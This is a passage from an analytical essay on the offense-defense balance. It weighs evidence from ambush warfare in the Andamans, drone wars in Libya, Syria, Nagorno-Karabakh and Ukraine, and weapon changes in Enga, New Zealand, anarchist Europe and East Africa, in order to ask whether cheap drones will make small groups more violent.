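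Critics object that scholars have never agreed on a definition of the offense-defense balance and that nobody can measure it. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) answers both objections. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has deployed $1 million of forces and an attacker needs $3 million of forces to take the territory, the balance is 3 to 1.

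Leaders have to estimate the offense-defense balance before a war, and they can get it badly wrong. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recount that historians often blame Europe's failure to foresee the grinding battles of the First World War on leaders who had not grasped how much machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. People's beliefs about the balance may therefore matter more than the actual balance for predicting who will attack.

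A strong offensive advantage may do less harm than a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense is much easier and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then arm heavily to prevent attacks and any war that breaks out is large. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. If this holds for small groups too, weapons that make attacks more frequent could still cause less total damage than a tense standoff.

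### The hidden archer

The anthropologist Raymond Kelly (2005) argues that weapons that kill at a distance once made attacking more dangerous. Three chimpanzees who find a lone neighbor can kill him safely, but three human hunters can't be sure that a neighbor who looks alone is alone, because hunters often work in teams and hide from their prey. He also carries a spear or a bow and knows the ground better. If he raises the alarm, his companions may cut off the intruders' retreat. The intruders have to move to attack, which makes them easier to notice, and a hunter who sees them first can kill one and slip away even if he is outnumbered.

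Kelly accepts that better weapons would help intruders who always knew exactly who was where, by adding to the effects of numbers and surprise. But in practice intruders make mistakes, and weapons make those mistakes deadlier. He concludes that the decisive factor is "detection, not weaponry."

His main evidence comes from the Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal, where hunting parties in the 19th century sometimes met at the borders of their territories. When two parties noticed each other at the same time, the smaller one withdrew. When only one noticed the other, it set an ambush, regardless of which party was larger. Thirteen encounters in the colonial records left six people dead and five seriously wounded. In 1863, two Andamanese guides urged a British patrol to turn back by miming a man's death from an arrow through the heart, although the patrol was large and had firearms.

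Kelly calls this an 85 percent casualty rate, but that is 11 casualties divided by 13 encounters rather than by the number of people involved, most of whom may have been unharmed. If ten people took part in each encounter, about 8 percent of them were casualties. British officials were also probably less likely to hear of encounters that ended without bloodshed.

Kelly counts the encounters as evidence against the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, because intruders could not attack with impunity and the larger party did not always win. But the encounters could also fit the hypothesis that Wrangham and Glowacki defend, since an archer who shot an intruder from hiding and escaped also killed at little risk to himself. Surprise gave him the advantage that chimpanzees get from numbers. Kelly writes that attackers always judged that they had a significant advantage, in numbers or in detection, before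 trying to kill. The encounters may therefore confirm that people kill when it is safe, while showing that the people defending their land were often the safer side. The casualty total can't settle the matter because it does not separate intruders from owners.

Kelly argues more broadly that fear of ambush kept neighbors from attacking each other. Fights over resources killed about 20 per 100,000 Andamanese a year, well below the chimpanzee rates. In the south of the islands, where neighbors were hostile, fear also kept people out of a strip about a third of a mile wide along their borders. Kelly calculates that this reduced the number of people an average territory could feed from 45 to 33. Ambush raised the risk of attacking (r) and lowered the benefit (B), since one successful killing did not make a neighbor's land safe to use.

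Attackers regained the advantage when they began to raid sleeping settlements at dawn. All the raiders were armed, while fewer than half of the people in the settlement were, and the raiders knew where to find their targets. The bow, which had protected hunters in the forest, made these raids deadlier because a settlement can't hide. Kelly thinks the change came from larger and better-organized groups, not a new weapon. The oldest firm archaeological evidence he cites is a cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, 12,000 to 14,000 years old.

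The weakest part of Kelly's argument is the chronology. Kelly infers a long era of peace, beginning with the throwing spear at least 400,000 years ago, mostly from how recent foragers behave, but nobody knows how often people attacked each other for most of that time. The mechanism is more convincing, and it is the part that applies to modern weapons.

### When the intruder is a machine

In Kelly's account, an intruder stays away because a hidden archer could kill him. If he sends a drone instead, the archer can only destroy the drone. In the decision rule, the ambush lowers p, the chance that the attack succeeds, but leaves r close to zero. To deter the attack, a defender has to make it fail so often that it isn't worth the price of the drone.

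Cheap drones make it difficult to deter attacks by defeating most of them. Suppose that burning a rival's warehouse is worth $50,000 to a gang, that each drone costs $1,000, and that the gang fears no punishment. The gang profits on average as long as more than one drone in 50 succeeds. Few human raiders would set out if 49 in 50 of them died. Drones let the gang attack from a distance without fear of death, and their low price lets it afford repeated failure.

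Detection may favor the attacker more often now than it did in the Andamans. A drone operator can look through the camera before striking, which removes some of the uncertainty that protected Kelly's lone hunter. People who live and work at known addresses are in much the same position as the sleeping villagers.

A defender might still ambush a drone's pilot. Welsch (2026), who keeps a database of Russian air attacks, describes in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* how better data links let Ukrainian drone crews work far enough from the front or the coast to avoid becoming targets. An autonomous weapon could reduce this danger further, because nobody would have to stay in contact with it. Kelly's argument therefore still helps explain whether a drone attack will succeed, but gives much less reason to expect fear to prevent one.

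### Hiding and finding in the air

Research on air warfare has reached a conclusion much like Kelly's. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) starts from the missiles and radars that armies have acquired since the 1960s, which can destroy almost any aircraft they detect. Aircraft have little to hide behind and stand out against the sky, but a radar has to transmit to search, and its signal can reveal its position. Whether or not the aircraft are drones, each side tries to find the other while staying hidden, and success depends on trained crews, jamming equipment and support from other forces.

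Calcara and colleagues tested three common beliefs about drones: that they easily get past air defenses, help the weaker side, and make close combat unnecessary. They chose three wars that commentators had cited as proof of a drone revolution.

In Libya in 2019 and 2020, two factions fought over Tripoli with drones that foreigners supplied and operated. The internationally recognized government lost 22 of its 24 drones. Its opponents had better air defenses at first, thanks to the United Arab Emirates. In November 2019, the government received missiles and jamming equipment from Turkey, and its drones could operate again. Its opponents' air-defense crews later switched off their radars, searched with optical sensors and began shooting down drones again, but too late to change the outcome.

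In Syria, the success of drone attacks depended heavily on the defender's skill. In January 2018, anti-government groups sent drones against two Russian bases. Russian forces shot down seven and took control of the rest electronically. Syrian troops did much worse against Turkish drones around Idlib in 2020, partly because Turkey was locating the troops by their phones. When they stopped using the phones and tightened security in other ways, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

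Drones did best in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan flew converted biplanes as bait, which led Armenian radar crews to give away their positions. Its drones and other weapons destroyed about 60 air defense systems early in the war. But Azerbaijan was the stronger side. It spent more than three times as much on its military as Armenia and had extensive Turkish help. Armenia's defenses were mostly obsolete, and Azerbaijan's advantage shrank when better ones arrived late in the war.

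These cases make it hard to believe that drones alone will let a militia defeat an army, but they are weaker evidence about whether drones help a militia kill people. Calcara and colleagues concentrated on aircraft weighing more than 600 kilograms, so their study is evidence about the effects of distance but hardly about the effects of low cost. They mention the small commercial drones of groups such as Hezbollah and the Islamic State mainly to point out their limits, describing them as suited to terror-like attacks and ambushes of individuals. Those uses are minor for an army but may be a small group's whole purpose.

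### Drone defense in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine allows a test with far cheaper and more numerous weapons. Since 2022 Russia has launched tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukrainian cities, many of them Iranian-designed Shaheds. People choose these drones' targets in advance, so the attacks are evidence about the effects of distance and, by military standards, low cost, but they provide little evidence about autonomous weapons.

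The balance shifted sharply within eight months, according to Welsch's database and an earlier issue of the same monitor from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

| Month | Long-range drones launched | Share intercepted | Not intercepted | Locations hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 | 979 |
| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 89% | 722 | 595 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | 458 |

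In October 2025, Russia hit about 18 locations for every 100 drones it launched, but by May 2026 it hit about six. The decline seems to have come mostly after the end of 2025, since the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, still counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December, or about 17 per 100.

One reason for the improvement is the interceptor, a small drone that hunts other drones. By the end of winter 2026, interceptors accounted for about 30 percent of the drones Ukraine destroyed, as Romanenko (2026) reports in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Their share of all the drones Russia launched must be lower. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* has a similarly confusing title. According to the defense minister, the interceptors' share of the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down had doubled.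 The overall interception rate could not have doubled, because it was already well above 50 percent.

Interceptors also lower the cost of defense. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, puts their price at $3,000 to $5,000 and quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of a 68 percent average success rate. At that rate, a defender uses about one and a half interceptors, costing roughly $4,400 to $7,400, for each drone it brings down, while a Shahed can cost more than $100,000. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine gives a similar success rate, above 60 percent, and says that bringing down a Shahed with an interceptor costs less than a twenty-fifth of the price of a Western missile. By Jervis's test of money, the defender now has the advantage against Shaheds, although these figures leave out radars, crews and the interceptors stationed in places Russia doesn't attack.

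However, a small group's drone may cost a few hundred dollars, which is less than the interceptor costs the defender. Most targets of small groups also have no air defense. Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptors in a year and coordinates them across the country, which a town council or a threatened judge cannot do.

The Ukrainian figures also rely heavily on a military that has reasons to report success. Russia mixes in decoys, whose main purpose is to distract and exhaust the defenders. If a count includes decoys, shooting one down raises the interception rate even though the decoy has served its purpose. Short-range drones are even harder to assess. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) reports a record number of interceptions of drones of various types, but not the number Russia launched, so readers can't calculate an interception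 rate.

In May 2026, when the interception rate was 91.5 percent, attacks still killed at least 274 civilians in Ukraine and injured 1,763, which Welsch describes as the worst monthly toll in four years. Drones caused only part of this toll, because Russia also fired 92 ballistic missiles that month and Ukraine stopped only about a quarter of them.

Both sides keep adapting, as Calcara and colleagues would expect. Russia has fitted some Shaheds with missiles to attack the aircraft that hunt them, according to another issue of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor. Russia may also be sending more Shaheds against targets near the front, where they have less air defense to cross. So much has changed in under a year that whether drones favor attack or defense depends on what the defender has learned and bought since the last attack, rather than on the drones alone.

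### What a 90 percent interception rate means

Stopping nine drones in ten sounds close to safety, but an attacker can send more than one. If a defender stops each of ten drones with a probability of 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, the defender would have to stop each drone with a probability of about 99.5 percent.

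A group that sends one drone a week for ten weeks has the same 65 percent chance of at least one success as one that sends all ten at once, provided nobody catches the group in the meantime and the defense doesn't improve. Finding the attackers after a failed attempt is therefore an important part of defense.

The drones' chances of getting through are rarely completely independent, because fog or a broken radar could make a defense fail against every drone at once. In the extreme case, all ten drones get through together 10 percent of the time and none do otherwise. The chance of at least one hit then falls from 65 percent under independence to 10 percent, but the average number of hits stays at one because each failure lets in all ten. An attacker who needs only one hit would therefore prefer independent chances, while one who wants a catastrophe would prefer linked ones.

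Large attacks could also exhaust a defense, lowering the share of drones it intercepts. Welsch finds little sign of this in Ukraine. During an attack on 2 June 2026 that included 73 missiles, the defenders still stopped 92 percent of the drones. But even if that share stays constant, sending ten times as many drones produces ten times as many hits.

### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between offense and defense can shift when attacker and defender increase their investments at the same rate, even if the weapons stay the same. Theorists have mostly treated the balance as fixed for a given group of states and era of technology, although Glaser and Kaufmann's definition lets it vary with how much the defender spends.

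One model of an invasion has ten points where an attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces, but can fit only one unit at each point. The defenders at a point can stop up to twice their own strength, and any excess breaks through. If each side has one unit, the attacker meets a tenth of a unit at its chosen point, and 0.8 units break through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units break through. With four, 0.8 do, and with five, none do. As both forces grow equally, the attacker benefits at first because it can attack at more points, but eventually the defender has enough strength at every point to stop it.

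Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It occurs if four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one point or more.

If a defender has 100 sites and can protect only ten, 90 are open to attack. An attacker who picks a site at random has a 90 percent chance of finding an open one, and an attacker who can tell which sites are protected will always find one. If both sides grow tenfold, the defender can protect all 100 sites, although some drones may still get past the defenses.

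The sites are rarely of equal value, and a sensible defender protects the ten most valuable. Attackers who want to hit one of those ten must then get past its defenses, while those who only want to frighten people can choose among the other 90. Protection may therefore shift violence from well-defended officials to lower-ranking ones, or from barracks to markets.

Missile defense behaves differently. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the literature on combat, an attacker fires A missiles and a defender fires D, spread evenly among them. If P is the chance that a defending missile hits its target and Q is the chance that an attacking missile does so when nothing stops it, then

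expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Doubling both sides' missiles leaves D/A unchanged but doubles the expected hits. With P at 0.9 and Q at 1, ten missiles on each side produce one expected hit, and a hundred on each side produce ten. The defender can't close all the gaps in its defense, however many missiles it has, because some would interfere with each other if it filled the air with them.

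Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defending drones might succeed where missiles can't, because they could hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers. They call this plausible but far from certain. Figures from Ukraine offer some support. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Russia launched 42 percent more drones per month, Ukraine expanded its defenses, and the number of drones that got through fell by 41 percent. But Ukraine's interceptors and coordination also improved in those months, so the increase in scale doesn't explain the whole drop.

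Small groups usually fight with little investment on either side, and the model predicts that extra investment at that level helps the attacker. A gang war involves few drones and even fewer defenses, and most of the possible targets are unprotected. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a similar suggestion by Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay that defense may be harder in fights between hunter-gatherer groups than in wars between countries. Low investment on both sides may partly explain why raids on sleeping camps were so safe for the raiders. The model also suggests that cheap drones will be most dangerous in the years before their victims can afford protection, if they ever can.

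### Striking and holding ground

Most offense-defense theory measures success by territory, but a small group may want only to kill one person, burn a depot or frighten a village. It doesn't have to occupy the place it hits, and its drone doesn't have to come back. The same weapons can therefore favor the defender in a war for land while making individual strikes easy.

An attacker that can strike from a distance may still fail to achieve its aims, or may need ground troops to achieve them. Russia's drones reach Ukrainian cities almost every night, yet Welsch sees no sign that they have achieved strategic aims such as the collapse of the energy supply. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the decisive battle was for the hilltop city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach it and then fought in the streets, while fog kept Azerbaijan's drones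 from helping them.

A gang that wants to tax a neighborhood, or a militia that wants to govern a district, also has to put people there, within reach of rivals' drones, so r goes back up for them. Both armies in Ukraine fly so many small drones above the front that they quickly find troops who move in the open, which makes any advance slow and dangerous. Small groups could benefit from this when they defend territory. A militia that already controls a valley could use cheap drones much as the Andamanese used their bows, to make soldiers and police afraid to enter it.

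## What happened when small groups got deadlier weapons in the past?

Small groups have changed weapons many times, and a few of those changes were quick enough that we can compare the violence before and after them. The fullest record comes from Enga, a highland province of Papua New Guinea, where young men took up shotguns and military rifles around 1990. These guns killed more reliably than bows and from further away, but good rifles were expensive, and rival clans soon had them too. Enga is therefore evidence about the effects of deadlier weapons and, to some extent, of longer range, but it is weak evidence about the effects of low prices and no evidence about autonomy.

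A new weapon can change how many attacks there are, how many people die in each, and who can start one, but a death toll doesn't separate these effects.

### Enga wars with bows

The Enga number about 500,000 and belong to clans of roughly 300 to 1,000 people, each of which defends its own land. Wiessner (2020), in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, explains that clans often fought their neighbors after an injury or insult. Rules limited the violence, because people had many in-laws in the enemy clan and relied on them for help.

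The science journalist Bruce Bower reports that historical accounts of 84 Enga wars go back some 350 years, and that each war killed 3.7 people on average. From about 1850, clans began to make peace by paying their enemies compensation in pigs and other valuables. Australia suppressed the fighting during its colonial rule, but it resumed a few years before Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975, according to *Youths, elders, and the wages of war in Enga province* (Wiessner 2010). Clans still fought with bows then. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has worked with the Enga since 1985, remembers taking her lunch up a hill to watch a war as if it were a football game.

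The Enga could have used guns earlier but chose not to, according to Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*. Wiessner attributes this to a desire to avoid carnage. Anyone looking only at the supply of guns would have predicted the switch to guns too early.

### Young men take over

In 1990 some young men broke with this custom, and an arms race followed. Wiessner and Pupu (2012) found in *Toward peace* that youths of about 17 to 28 took charge of wars between clans. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles. Clans also hired skilled gunmen, known as "Rambos" or "hiremen."

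University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) describes an elder who tried to settle a conflict in the old way. Young men with high-powered weapons told him, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone." Elders had once disciplined young men through years of bachelors' rituals, arranged their marriages, and negotiated the peace when a war ended. Now a few men with rifles could start or prolong a war without the elders. Of all the changes in Enga, this one most resembles what people fear from drones, because fewer people had to agree before an attack could happen.

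Other things changed besides guns. Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars* describes a surge in the number of young, uneducated men when the guns arrived, and adds that the national police eventually withdrew. Inequality had been growing since before independence. *The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes a sudden return of tribal warfare in several highland regions in the middle to late 1970s, well before the Enga took up guns, so something else had already made people readier to fight.

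### Number of wars and deaths per war

From 1991 to 2010, Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, recorded 501 wars that killed 4,816 people, about 1 percent of the population. That is about 240 deaths a year, or 48 to 60 per 100,000 people.

| Period | Mean deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

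The first wars with guns were about five times as deadly as the wars in the historical accounts. Those accounts are an unreliable baseline, since people may have forgotten small wars or miscounted the dead in large ones. The 1980s are a fairer comparison because clans then fought with bows under mostly modern conditions. The University of Utah says those wars had fewer casualties, so the guns probably caused much of the increase.

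The number of wars followed a different course. Wiessner and Pupu write that both war deaths and the frequency of war "declined radically" after people turned back to their elders. The University of Utah's account has the number of wars rising until about 2009. The totals support a rise. If each five-year period had seen the same number of wars, the average for the whole 20 years would have been

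(19 + 17 + 10 + 5) / 4 = 12.75 deaths per war

The 501 wars killed 4,816 people, so the actual average was about 9.6 deaths per war. More of the wars must have taken place in the later periods, when each one killed fewer people. The two accounts are compatible if the number of wars rose for most of the period and then dropped sharply. Pacific Standard reports that it fell from a peak of 149 to 28 by 2010–2011.

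Wiessner defines a war as an organized armed conflict that ends with a peace agreement, which may explain part of the pattern. If two clans fight for three years, 20 people die, and they make peace only at the end, that is one war with 20 deaths. If elders arrange peace after each year's fighting and the fighting then resumes, it is three wars with about seven deaths each. Faster peacemaking can therefore raise the number of wars and lower the deaths per war even if just as many people die. But this cannot explain the whole improvement, because according to Pacific Standard the death rate fell nearly fourfold between 2000 and 2011.

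Guns may still have led to more wars at first. Live Science reports that both the number of wars and the deaths in each spiked after guns arrived. But wars were most frequent long after guns became common, so something else must have caused much of the later increase. The evidence that guns made wars deadlier is much stronger than the evidence that they made wars more common.

### Peace with the guns still there

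Deaths began to fall around 2005, even though the Enga kept their guns. Much of the peacemaking went through Operation Mekim Save, a branch of the village courts that the Enga set up in 1982 to settle tribal fights. Senior magistrates hear both sides in the open air, sometimes over several sessions, until the parties agree. Wiessner writes that compensation in these cases has no upper limit, and that people usually pay considerably more than the settlement requires for the sake of peace and their clan's honor.

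The University of Utah reports that 98 percent of the cases in these courts ended in an order for compensation, a mediated settlement or an agreement to keep negotiating. Only 10 percent of cases in the state's district courts ended in a fine or jail. Witnesses failed to appear, or people withdrew the case and took it to the customary court. By then the magistrates also had mobile phones and vehicles, so they could reach disputes before they grew.

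Clans had a reason to restrain their own fighters because the whole clan had to pay compensation for what one gunman did. Pacific Standard reports that people came to call those who repeatedly cost them money "rubbish men." In the decision rule, this raises R, the harm from punishment, and the people who impose that punishment know the attacker well. The fighters also depended on their neighbors' money and approval. Wiessner told Live Science that when the public withdrew its support, "there wasn't much the youth could do."

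The courts don't fully explain the peace, because they had existed through the worst years of the fighting. Wiessner lists economic exhaustion first among the causes of peace, then the courts, and then Christianity, which gave people who already wanted to stop fighting a shared reason to do so. The courts probably worked because people were ready to use them. But the psychologist Steven Pinker told Bower that even at their most peaceful, the Enga had homicide rates several times those of modern Western countries.

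Cheap drones might weaken two of these restraints. A clan pays compensation when everyone knows whose man fired, but a drone's user may be hard to identify. Gunmen also depended on other people's money because their rifles cost thousands of dollars, while a young man may be able to buy a small drone himself.

### Retaliation and the balance of power

In *From Spears to M-16s* (2006), Wiessner proposes that wars in simple societies are largely retaliation. A clan that suffers an injury strikes back to restore a balance of power, so that it can resume exchange with its neighbors on equal terms. She disputes the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that groups kill mainly when they can do so at little risk, because it doesn't account for how much groups need each other for marriage, production and trade.

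The Enga had a lot of exchange to protect. Before Europeans arrived, their largest trading network, the Tee, involved 60,000 people and hundreds of thousands of pigs. The usual causes of war also fit Wiessner's account. After a brawl, a rape or the theft of a pig, she says, a clan has to show that it is strong enough to defend itself. In the decision rule, such a clan attacks because waiting is risky, since others may take it for an easy target if it does nothing.

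If clans fight to restore a balance, they should stop once it is restored, but if they fight because they see an opportunity, they should keep attacking when they are winning. The Enga have done both. Wiessner describes intensive wars in the first half of the 19th century, after the sweet potato arrived, that changed who held land across Enga. For about a century afterward, people mostly kept warfare in check, probably because trading with neighbors became more valuable than taking their land.

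Both hypotheses could also be right, each about a different decision. A clan may go to war over an injury and then choose a moment when its men can kill safely. The ambushes of the 1990s seem to fit this pattern. They may also explain why people weren't safe even when both sides had guns. Owning a rifle gives a man little protection from someone hiding beside the road, and wars remained almost as deadly in the late 1990s as in the first years of the arms race.

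If Wiessner is right, deadlier weapons are dangerous partly because they make it harder to keep retaliation proportionate. Men who set out to avenge one death can easily kill ten people with automatic rifles, and their enemies then have nine more deaths to avenge.

### The killing returns

Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that another cycle of violence could follow. They pointed to a growing number of discontented young men and to political conflict over natural resources. They also expected clan members to become less willing to pay compensation for relatives they barely knew.

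One of the worst of the new wars began in November 2021, when members of the Yopo alliance allegedly killed a Palinau man over a piece of land. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program attributes at least 60 deaths to the war between the two alliances by the end of August 2023. A ceasefire that September lasted until February 2024, when an ambush killed an estimated 60 to 70 people, according to witnesses and some of the killers. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribal violence in Papua New Guinea kills dozens of combatants and bystanders* (2024) reports that police first announced 53 dead fighters, then revised the count to at least 26, plus an unknown number of bystanders. In the police account, the victims were on their way to attack a neighboring tribe when fighters on that tribe's side ambushed them. Like the Alaskan raiders, these men faced disaster once they lost surprise, even though they had modern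 rifles and hired gunmen.

The alliances signed peace accords in July 2024, but fighting broke out again in August 2025. ReliefWeb's *Papua New Guinea* (2025) lists five deaths in the Tsak Valley that month. Elsewhere in Enga, attackers struck a funeral gathering, at least 12 people suffered gunshot wounds and other injuries, and up to four villages burned. After another ceasefire in 2026, groups handed in 76 weapons, 35 of them homemade guns, according to NBC PNG's *76 guns, two grenades surrendered in Enga amnesty exercise* (2026). A draft survey estimates that roughly 100,000 illegal weapons are in circulation, so the groups surrendered only a tiny share. In June, Jimal's *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course Following Killings* (2026) reported more deaths in the town of Laiagam.

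Nobody has published a count for these years that is comparable to the earlier one. Fighters interviewed for *Women trafficked, kids taught to shoot in PNG's tribal warfare industry* (Faa and Gunga, 2026) estimated that their alliance had lost around 800 people in seven years. If they are right, one alliance has been losing about 115 people a year, nearly half the yearly average for all of Enga from 1991 to 2010. The fighters may have reason to exaggerate their losses, but ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026) also describes a change for the worse, from customary warfare to sustained, professionalized violence that systematically targets civilians.

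The guns were there throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why peace held around 2010 and failed a decade later. *PNG politicians, pastors supply weapons to fuel deadly tribal wars* (Fotheringham, 2024) reports steady violence in Enga since the 2022 national elections. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) points to heavy rain and displacement, which bring people into conflict over land. Money also matters, because wealthy people far from the fighting buy guns for remote tribes to protect land, mining interests and political seats, according to the draft survey that Faa and Gunga describe. These backers already avoid the risks of fighting because other people take them, and a drone would let a fighter avoid them too.

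Customary peacemaking has also become harder. Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025), in *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, argue that it always included a long period of tending relationships after the fighting stopped. They think local peacemakers now need funding and the support of security forces, because the state is involved and the weapons are so lethal. They also propose that businesspeople and politicians put up money as a guarantee, which they would lose if they supported violence.

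### Muskets in New Zealand

Maori groups fought one another with clubs and spears long before Europeans brought guns, and the first few guns made little difference. In about 1807, the northern Ngapuhi had some muskets but still lost badly when Ngati Whatua ambushed them at Moremonui. The Ngapuhi leader Hongi Hika survived, and in 1820 he visited England. On his way home he traded many of the gifts he had received there for several hundred muskets. From 1821 he led large expeditions against groups to the south that had few or no guns, and killed large numbers of people, often inside their forts.

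His advantage lasted only a few years. Other groups grew potatoes and prepared flax to trade for muskets, and they rebuilt their forts to withstand gunfire. By the early 1830s most groups had guns, and attackers could no longer expect easy victories. The wars had largely ended by about 1840. Estimates of the dead run as high as 20,000, perhaps a fifth of the Maori population, but they are rough because nobody counted at the time.

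In 1835, two Maori groups with guns invaded the Chatham Islands, far to the east of New Zealand, where the Moriori inhabitants had no guns and a long-standing law against killing. The invaders killed roughly 300 of about 1,700 people and enslaved the rest. They faced very little risk, so the invasion closely fits the imbalance-of-power hypothesis.

On the main islands, the effect of muskets is harder to separate from that of other changes. In *Making Peoples* (1996), the historian James Belich emphasizes the potato, which produced so much food for so little work that large war parties could travel further and stay away longer. Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* (2003) that muskets did not cause the wars, which continued an older Maori way of fighting in which groups had to avenge past injuries. Many of Hongi's victims were old enemies. Muskets probably let him avenge injuries that would otherwise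 have gone unavenged, as we would expect if the weapons made violence more likely.

Muskets clearly made the early campaigns deadlier and probably made them more frequent, though potatoes also contributed to the frequency. Muskets did much less to change who could start a war. Chiefs still raised and led the expeditions, and those near the ports had the first chance to buy guns. The wars faded as these early buyers lost their advantage, which suggests that equal arms restored some caution, but Christianity was also spreading and people were tired of war. Unlike a drone pilot, however, a musketeer had to come within range of his enemy's musket.

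### Dynamite and the anarchists

Dynamite is the closest historical match for a cheap drone in price and availability. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and companies sold it widely for mining and construction. It was much more powerful than gunpowder and safer to handle than the liquid explosive it contained. In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin uses dynamite to show how technology that anyone can buy ends up arming terrorists. She argues that terrorists rarely choose the most advanced weapons and prefer ones that are cheap, simple, and easy to carry and hide. She expects drones and other new commercial technologies to follow the same path.

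Dynamite's main effect was to let a handful of people, or even one, carry out an attack large enough to damage a public building. Irish republicans bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885, and anarchists bombed apartment houses, a restaurant, a café and the parliament in Paris between 1892 and 1894. Bombings became more common, and Cronin stresses that cheap newspapers spread news of each one to possible imitators.

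The attacks killed fewer people than the panic suggested. Auguste Vaillant's bomb in the French parliament in 1893 killed nobody, and Émile Henry's in a Paris café two months later killed one person. A few attacks killed many more. In 1893, an anarchist killed about 20 people by throwing bombs into the audience of a Barcelona opera house. Still, anarchists outside Russia probably killed no more than a few hundred people over several decades with all their weapons combined, about as many as Enga's wars killed in an ordinary year.

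Anarchists also kept using older weapons. They stabbed the president of France in 1894 and the empress of Austria in 1898, and they shot the king of Italy in 1900 and the president of the United States in 1901. All four killers got within a few steps of their victims, and the authorities caught all of them. A weapon that was safer for the attacker would have made these attacks little more appealing, because the men were willing to die or go to prison.

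When dynamite arrived, other things were also encouraging violence. Some anarchists had begun to preach that a spectacular attack would inspire workers to revolt, and harsh punishments of their comrades gave them a motive for revenge. Political bombings also happened before dynamite. Royalists tried to kill Napoleon with a gunpowder bomb in 1800, and Felice Orsini threw bombs at Napoleon III in 1858. Some later bombings may therefore have replaced attacks that would have used other weapons.

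Miners, farmers and builders across Europe and America handled dynamite, and hardly any of them attacked anyone. Either very few people were close to turning violent, or something other than the price and power of explosives held them back. Anarchist attacks later declined in most countries while dynamite remained on sale, much as violence fell in Enga without the weapons disappearing. Governments controlled explosives more tightly and their police forces began to cooperate, but workers also gained legal unions and parties, which offered them more than bombs did.

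### Automatic rifles in East African cattle raiding

Herders in the borderlands of Uganda, Kenya, Ethiopia and what is now South Sudan have long raided each other for cattle, at first with spears and later also with some older rifles. When Idi Amin's government fell in 1979, his soldiers abandoned the barracks at Moroto in northeastern Uganda, and local herders took thousands of guns. Many more came from wars in neighboring countries, until automatic rifles were common among herders.

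Raids became deadlier. *Cattle Raiding, Cultural Survival, and Adaptability of East African Pastoralists* (Gray et al., 2003) describes armed raiding as a major cause of death among men in Karamoja, the region around Moroto. It is less clear whether the rifles also made raids more frequent. A severe famine struck Karamoja in 1980 and left many families without herds. Traders later began to buy stolen cattle for distant markets, so a raider could sell far more animals than he could keep. Hunger and trade both raise B, the benefit of an attack in the decision rule, whatever weapon the raider carries.

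In parts of the region, young men with rifles could raid without their elders' approval, much as in Enga. But small parties with rifles were not always enough. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011), covers 88 recent raids by the Turkana of Kenya. The raiding parties had several hundred men, and communities beat or fined those who deserted. The herds' owners had rifles too, so attackers still needed large parties, and each man still risked his life.

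In *Nuer Dilemmas* (1996), the anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson found that guns also affected how the Nuer of South Sudan thought about killing. Someone who killed with a spear believed the dead man's blood put him in danger until he had gone through a ritual. With guns, fighters often couldn't tell whose bullet had killed, which also complicated the payment of cattle to the victim's family. Rebel commanders told their fighters that deaths in the war against the government did not carry the same danger. This is some of the best evidence from real conflict that killing from a distance can weaken both a killer's sense of responsibility and the customs that hold him to account. But the commanders had their own reasons to want willing fighters, so it is hard to say how much was due to the guns.

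In 2001 and 2002 Uganda's government collected thousands of guns in Karamoja, then sent soldiers elsewhere to fight a rebellion. Neighbors who had kept their guns raided the people who had given theirs up, and many of the victims armed themselves again.

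## What can small armed groups do with drones, and what does autonomy add?

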